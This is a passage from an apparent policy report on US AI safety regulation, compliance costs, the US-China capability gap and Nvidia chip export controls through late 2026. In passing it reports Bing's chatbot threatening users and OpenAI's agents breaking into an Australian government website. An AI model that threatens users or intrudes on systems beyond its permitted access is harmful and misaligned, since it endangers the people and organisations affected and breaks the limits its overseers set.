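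Musk's position is the hardest to classify. He supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, and SpaceX signed the Accord in 2026, but he has not set out a consistent programme for federal AI law.

The table gives each man's position on the basis of his most recent clear statements or his company's actions, as of December 2026.

| Person | Main routes to the administration | What he wants from AI policy | Business interest |
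|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Former czar; co-chair of PCAST; podcast | One federal framework in place of state laws; looser chip controls; any slowdown left to companies | Craft Ventures' stakes in AI companies |
| Marc Andreessen | PCAST; former colleagues in government | A federal law that replaces state rules and spares start-ups | Shares in OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and many start-ups |
| Jensen Huang | PCAST; direct calls | Freedom to sell chips abroad, including to China | Nvidia's chip sales |
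| Mark Zuckerberg | PCAST; White House meetings | Safety controls that companies run themselves | Meta's AI products and advertising |
| Elon Musk | Largest donor of 2024; former special government employee | Unclear; has supported some binding safety rules | SpaceX and xAI |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's lobbying and meetings | Federal rules in place of state ones; has discussed a slowdown | OpenAI, which faces the cost of complying with state laws |
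| Dario Amodei | White House meetings | Binding safety rules; tight chip controls; has discussed a slowdown | Anthropic, which gains if controls hold back Chinese rivals |

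## Does safety regulation slow AI companies down?

Sacks, Andreessen and their allies say that safety regulation slows American AI companies down. Their argument has five steps:

1. Complying with rules costs money and time.
2. Much of that cost is the same whatever a firm's size, so it weighs most on small firms.
3. When states write different rules, companies pay the cost several times over.
4. When a law is unclear, companies hold back products to be safe.
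5. Companies therefore build less, and innovation falls.

Economists have found evidence for some of these steps in other industries, but how far they apply to AI depends on the rule. A law covering every business that screens job applicants with software is very different from one covering a few companies that train frontier models.

The most careful version of the case comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who wants more oversight of frontier AI and who joined the White House as an AI adviser in spring 2025. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepted that AI could help people commit serious crimes and that society should build safeguards at the frontier first, but he doubted that a government regulator could keep up. By his estimate, an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so a threshold that covers only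 the largest companies today will later cover small firms, some of which will be unable to comply. Companies also update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to regulate a model as a finished product.

Ball proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost and method, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

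Ball says frontier developers should, among other things, monitor for misuse, publish information about risks and give the government models to test before release. Safety advocates want much the same things, so the disagreement is mostly about who checks that developers do them. The most careless developer may stay out of a voluntary scheme. Certifiers would also depend on the companies they judge, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Some victims of misuse would lose a legal claim they have now.

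### What compliance costs

In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said this was far too low. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to check the estimate in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (2025) by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart took the results as a sign that officials underestimate compliance costs, although ChatGPT's figure was below the official one and Grok's was close to it.

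*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) used a similar method on the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. The chatbots' estimates of compliance time ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates were based on a 2025 draft that, unlike the final law, required outside audits and barred the release of "unreasonably" risky models.

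None of these figures is based on timing anyone's work. Official estimates of paperwork are not much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review that found agencies had underestimated one burden by as much as $270 million and overestimated another by more than 12 million hours.

Even the highest estimate is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. At $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's calculations, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million. The draft applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the paperwork would add at most about 1%. Training costs have risen quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for GPT-4 and quotes a 2024 forecast of about $1 billion for that year's frontier models and $10 billion for the next generation. The estimates leave out the share that large developers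 in New York must pay toward running the state office that enforces the law.

There seems to be no published estimate of what California's SB 53 costs each company. Its main duties resemble those in New York's final law, so its cost is probably similar.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) lists two estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act. Moritz Laurer and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, put it at up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, with the maximum applying to a company that does none of the required work already. Koh and colleagues put it at up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both figures concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and do not apply to frontier training runs.

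Laws on the everyday use of AI can cost more in total because they apply to so many businesses. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used AI models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about people, would cost $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

| Rule | Who it covers | Estimated cost per company or system | Who made the estimate |
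|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule (proposed) | At most 15 companies | 333 hours a year | Commerce Department |
| Biden's reporting rule (proposed) | At most 15 companies | 280 to 1,140 hours in year one | Rinehart, using AI models |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025 draft) | Frontier developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in year one | Rinehart, using AI models |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems | Up to 17% of a system's cost; up to €400,000 for some types | Laurer and colleagues; Koh and colleagues |
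| California's AB 1018 (bill) | Businesses that automate important decisions | $2 million to $6 million over ten years | Rinehart, using AI models |

Delays could hurt AI companies more than paperwork does. Under New York's law, a company can publish its safety report on the day it releases the model, and it needs nobody's approval. A rule that made companies wait a month for a government test would hurt them much more, because rivals could release a better model in the meantime.

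### Small firms

The claim about small firms is strong in general but weak for the American frontier laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 originally set the threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet SB 53's revenue test, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

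Under the final text published by the New York State Senate, a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still report serious safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, which most developers publish anyway. The law's main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large developers.

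Opponents had a better argument against the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, pointed out that this version covered some developers who spent only $5 million on computing to distil a frontier model (train a smaller model to imitate it). It warned that the bill would discourage research and slow the growth of AI jobs and investment. The final law defines frontier models by the 10^26 figure and has no $5 million test.

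These changes address much of Ball's worry. As computing gets cheaper, more small firms will cross the 10^26 threshold, but they will take on the heavier duties only if their revenue grows too. The changes also make it hard to see Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 as an attempt to shut out competitors, because the law puts more duties on Anthropic than on its smaller rivals.

### Different state rules and unclear duties

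The patchwork of state laws that Andreessen warned about has burdened frontier developers only mildly so far. New York rewrote its law to follow California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes, so a company can use much of the same safety plan in both states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses the remaining differences, such as the deadline for incident reports, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. The patchwork would become a serious problem if two states imposed incompatible requirements, or if many states passed broad laws like AB 1018.

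Unclear duties are a more serious problem. Anthropic generally supports regulation, but its co-founder Jack Clark said that some key definitions in the RAISE Act were "overly broad/unclear", according to the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it mostly held companies to promises they had already made. The final law removed the vaguest duty, a ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable" risk. It now counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

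But it also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less, which would hardly slow the company down but could make the plans less useful.

### What economists have found

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used data from 1994 to 2007 on 182,347 French firms to study whether these requirements discouraged innovation.

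The researchers found that larger firms were more likely to hold a patent, but that the share dropped among firms with just under 50 employees, which suggests that some had stopped trying to grow. For a stronger test, they looked at exporters whose foreign markets expanded for reasons outside their control. A 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%.

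The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical innovation, which Aghion and colleagues measured by later citations and by how novel a patent's text was. They reasoned that a firm willing to pay the cost of crossing the threshold would want to grow well past it. But they note that Griffith and Macartney found the opposite in a 2014 comparison of multinational companies' patents across countries with stricter and looser employment laws.

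The French study is good evidence that size thresholds can discourage growth, and an AI company with revenue of $490 million might face similar pressure. But $1.1 million of compliance work is about 0.2% of that revenue, and companies that train frontier models usually hope to earn many billions, so they are unlikely to stop growing at the threshold to avoid some reports.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and is a closer comparison, since it regulates software. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and new app releases fell by 47.2%. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

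Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the drop in apps on its store. Google had started removing outdated and low-quality apps, and the store lost more than 116,000 in a single day almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, also subject to the GDPR, had no similar fall. This is a strong objection, but Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because Apple charges developers $99 a year, so many of its least valuable apps had probably gone already.

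A survey in the original study provides stronger evidence. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. So the GDPR probably reduced the number of apps, but by much less than a third.

The GDPR applies to businesses of every size and restricts the use of personal data, which many apps sold or used for advertising. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small firms from most duties and do not restrict how developers earn money. The app study is therefore more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which also apply to small companies, than to the American frontier laws.

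In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to innovate in ways that can more than cover the cost of compliance. Later studies support only part of this claim. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American manufacturers that spent more on pollution control later spent more on research, but did not patent more. In 2011 Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven countries and reported that stricter policies led to more environmental research, but that the gains did not cover the cost of the rules. By analogy, AI safety regulation would probably lead to better testing and monitoring tools, but there is little reason to think it would make companies faster overall.

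### Europe's delay

Opponents of regulation in the United States often point to Europe as a warning. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Parliament agreed in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The change took effect on July 27. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing will now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts will start in August 2028.

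The official reason for the postponement was that the EU was not ready. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. The European Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the postponement was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. American and European technology companies had been lobbying for easier rules, so readiness was probably not the only reason.

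This is good evidence that unclear duties are expensive, since the regulator itself accepted the point, but weaker evidence that the rules are too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they are too strict, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly give Brussels more time.

The EU also cut some paperwork for smaller companies. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* gives the limit as 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. Eunews (2025) reported an expected saving of at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts savings at up to €5 billion by 2029, but for the whole package of digital reforms, not just AI.

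The EU postponed its rules on particular uses of AI but did not delay its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Of the two sets, the rules for general-purpose models more closely resemble safety regulation of frontier models. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

Companies complain about the burden of regulation. KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, quotes a mid-sized industrial firm that spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without improving its product. A small legal technology firm reported that the relevant rules run to about a thousand pages, more than it could study properly. KIBV calls these cases representative, but it picked them while campaigning to change the law. Neither firm mentioned leaving Europe or shrinking.

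The clearest examples of companies withholding AI products from Europe involve laws other than safety regulation. In 2024, Meta withheld a new model that could process images from the EU in a dispute over privacy rules, and Apple delayed AI features there, citing competition law. These cases show that legal uncertainty can delay a release. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the large laboratories have kept releasing models. This is some evidence that the law has not slowed them much, but it is not conclusive, because nobody knows what they would have released without it.

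### Accidents can also slow companies down

Supporters of regulation reply that accidents and lost trust also slow adoption. In October 2023, for example, a self-driving car operated by Cruise in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A safety rule that prevented the accident could have been worth far more to Cruise than it cost.

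Still, a bad incident does not always drive customers away. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem and kept offering the chatbot, and chatbots became far more popular afterwards. So fear of an accident gives a chatbot company less incentive to be careful than it gives a company whose vehicles can hit people.

### How much evidence should come first?

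Opponents of safety rules often say that governments should wait for better evidence of danger. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that the government should not create new rules for AI until it understands what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, the earlier California bill on frontier AI.

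Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish anything embarrassing. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong with Bing. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also noted that tobacco companies once called for more research to delay regulation, and that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

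The tobacco comparison is a little unfair. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, while warnings about AI catastrophe in 2024 relied mostly on argument. If a lack of evidence were a reason to regulate, governments could justify regulating almost anything. Casper and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking first for rules that produce information, such as requirements to document and report risks. These rules are cheap, and legislators can use the information to decide whether to go further.

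People who demand proof that AI is dangerous should also have to show that the rules do harm. Nobody has published figures on how many hours companies spend complying with SB 53 or how many releases it has delayed. Evidence on the danger should come sooner than those figures, at least in New York, which must publish an annual report on AI safety incidents from 2028.

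## Would safety rules let China overtake the United States?

Even a rule that burdened companies only slightly could be a mistake if the United States had almost no lead to spare. By September 2026, Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a security reason, saying American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

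The rivalry argument is that safety rules slow American companies, China catches up, and the result is more dangerous than anything the rules would have prevented. This is right only if the American lead is small, the rules use up a real part of it, China keeps going at full speed, and being ahead brings some safety or security that being level would not.

At his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was ahead in AI by "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A country with a year's lead could spend a few weeks on testing and still be ahead.

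### How big is the lead?

The smallest estimates of the American lead come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Arena scores to compare the best American and Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap was 2.7% by March 2026.

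A percentage is an odd way to express this gap, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A model rated *d* points higher than another should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The best models scored around 1,500 by 2026, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, down from at least 85% in 2023. Chinese models have therefore caught up a great deal in ordinary conversation. But many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes are a weaker measure of ability at difficult work such as hacking or research.

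The same report put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) cautions that Chinese state investment funds complicate the comparison. Even so, American companies probably have far more money to spend, so the cost of complying with a few safety rules is less likely to decide which country leads.

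*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

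When Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. It then grew by a day each day for 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. An estimate of this kind keeps rising until a better open-weight model is released, then falls sharply, so "three months" describes the gap on one date. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the American lead in research is longer than the lead in products.

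Epoch AI, a research group, estimated somewhat larger gaps. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models from any country had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

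Hacking ability matters more to Bessent's security argument than popularity with users. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at designing web pages. That month, British and American government testers found that its hacking skills were "significantly below" those of the leading models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In April, the American agency involved, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which succeeded Biden's AI Safety Institute at NIST, had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind.

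| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best model from each country, by users' votes | 2.7% of the Arena score |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best model from each country, on many tests | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |

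An American lead of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. That is small enough for a long delay to matter, but the two countries are not close to tied. The lead may also be growing. In late November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that it could reach nine months, as Chinese companies found it harder to get chips and to copy American models.

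### How much of the lead would a review use up?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not make companies wait for approval, so they do not directly shorten the US lead over China. A government review before release could, and in 2026 Trump signed an order that set a review period for new models. In the worst case, a company would finish a model and then have to wait out the whole review before releasing it.

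| Length of review | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of an 8-month lead | Share of a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 97% | 37% | 25% |
| 30 days | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| 14 days | 15% | 6% | 4% |

A 90-day review would use up nearly all of the US lead over China if the shortest estimate of that lead is correct. A 14-day review would use up only a small part of the lead on any estimate.

The real delay should be shorter, because companies also test their models before release. If the government gets access on the day the company starts its own tests, the review delays release only by the number of days it continues after those tests end. For example, if the company needs 30 days for its own tests, a 90-day review adds 60 days, while a 30-day or 14-day review adds none. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Companies now release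 models much more often, so they probably spend much less time on testing, but that time would have to be very short for a two-week review to cause a serious delay.

This works only if the government has enough skilled testers to start on time. If a company changed its model late, the testers would also have to repeat some of their work. If they could forbid a release, the delay could last far longer than the official period, though they would presumably have found a problem that justified it.

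A late release also delays customers more than research. While the government tests one model, the company can use it internally and train the next one, so a 30-day wait before every release delays the whole series by a total of 30 days. The company does lose a month of revenue and user feedback, and 90 days without sales could seriously reduce what it can spend on chips.

The delay might slow Chinese companies too. Tom's Hardware describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories have gained a lot by distilling American models, though several deny it. To the extent that this is true, Chinese companies would have to wait for an American model's release before copying it, so the United States would keep part of its lead.

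### Would China carry on at full speed?

China already regulates AI, and its rules for public chatbots are stricter than those in the United States. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the Chinese public. The content it generates must reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 measures exempt research and products that the public in China cannot use.

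Chinese officials wrote these rules mainly to control what people read and say, and the 2023 measures have nothing like SB 53's requirement to plan for catastrophes. The rules are therefore weak evidence that China would accept American-style safety rules. But they do count against the idea that a country requiring any check before release will lose the race, because Chinese companies closed much of the gap with American ones during the same years in which they had to get official clearance for their chatbots at home.

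Trump and Xi also discussed AI safeguards several times in 2026. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. At the Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

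They met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

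Trump's position in Shenzhen was unclear. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, he told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should write its own.

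The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to show that it was not an attack. The channel's usefulness depends largely on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

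Xi has little to lose by asking for caution, since the country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down. Some Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Washington, saying the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was getting ahead (Asia Times, 2026). There is good evidence that China will discuss safeguards, but very little about whether it would slow development, because Trump has not asked it to.

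### What would the lead be good for?

A lead in hacking ability can help defenders, because many attacks will fail if American companies can find and fix weaknesses several months before attackers get equally good tools. But the time is short. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in April 2026 that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away, Axios reported. American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model, which is the strongest argument made by those who stress rivalry with China.

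A lead over China does not protect against accidents with American models, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government website. A thief could also quickly end the lead by copying a model's weights. SB 53 helps keep America ahead by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Competition with China is a good argument against long waits before release, but a very weak one against rules on security or incident reporting.

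People who expect AI to begin improving itself very quickly might reply that even two weeks could be decisive. But if they are right, an uncontrolled system would also be most dangerous then, so testing would matter more.

### Chips

Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. If a lead over China is as important as the administration says, selling those chips to Chinese companies is a much bigger risk than a short review.

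The United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a broader rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It let 18 close allies and partners buy freely, kept the ban on sales to China and other adversaries, and capped sales to most other countries, partly so that Chinese companies could not get chips through them. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

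The administration then changed its mind about the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay within the export limits for China. In April 2025 officials stopped sales by requiring a licence. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said it would get the licences. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The formal rule followed in January 2026. It required officials to review each licence application instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia could ship China no more than half the number it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government collected 25% through a tariff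 when the chips entered the United States on their way to China, possibly because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Some of the checks on chip sales to China look weak. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer. The company's listed address was an empty building, and its owners had ties to an investment firm that the United States had restricted.

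#### The case for selling

Sacks and Huang argued that the United States is safer if China depends on American technology. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with its CUDA software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes a lot of work. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gets the whole market and can use the income to improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the critics. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for American research, and that smuggling shows that controls can be evaded but does not show that stricter ones would work.

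Critics reply that Chinese laboratories' greatest shortage is computing power. The United States had licensed some Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200 chips each, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That many chips would make a cluster about the size that owners had to report under Biden's order. In practice, it could complete a frontier training run in perhaps a month or two.

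Keeping China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing to let companies buy them, but it restricted H200 imports and told companies to favour Chinese chips. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The plan to keep China dependent has therefore mostly failed, but because so few chips were delivered, the sales probably did less harm than critics feared.

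Export controls on chips seem to protect the US lead better than avoiding safety rules would. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed releases after the United States made it harder to rent Nvidia chips abroad. If controls widened the US lead from three months to nine, a full 30-day review would take up a ninth of it instead of a third.

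It is hard to argue both that a few weeks of testing would endanger the United States and that China should have hundreds of thousands of American chips. A person could still consistently want American companies to release models quickly and sell chips everywhere. Each position also suited the companies that argued for it. Anthropic's support for tight chip controls is good for its business too, but it fits more easily with concern about the US lead over China.

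#### Huang's access, and what changed in late 2026

The chip decisions are among the clearest cases of an executive with access to Trump getting what he wanted. In late 2025 Huang met Trump while Congress was considering the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House backing, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. Trump's decision on the H200 came soon afterwards.

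Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, made months before the H200 decision. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the gift affected the decision. Trump also didn't give Huang everything he wanted. Nvidia asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, and the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

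Huang's position weakened in November 2026, when he left his job after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over chip exports. American officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him. He returned as chief executive after 11 days, with Trump's help. On December 1 he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, but said the company had never knowingly sold to a customer it expected to divert them.

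The administration tightened its policy while Huang was out of office. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent had recently criticised the Commerce Department's enforcement. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking software, and signalled that it was open to limits on sales to American adversaries.

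Congress has gone further. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills to this year's defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more power over export licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after they leave the United States.
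- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China.

Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he already supports part of the first bill. But a law would also stop him, or a later president, from lifting the restriction as part of a deal. The White House can still lobby for changes before Congress publishes the final text. It lobbied against the Gain AI Act a year earlier.

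## What did the Trump administration change in federal AI safety policy in 2025?

Trump began undoing Biden's AI policy on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI. In the opening section of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he attacked diversity programmes, immigration policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI. He was keeping a promise in the Republican platform, and nothing in the text of the rescission suggests that anyone had weighed up the AI order's reporting duty on its own merits.

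Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and put no duties on companies. He told the White House science adviser, the national security adviser and Sacks to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and have the agencies drop or rewrite whatever stood in the way of that policy. The three also had 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

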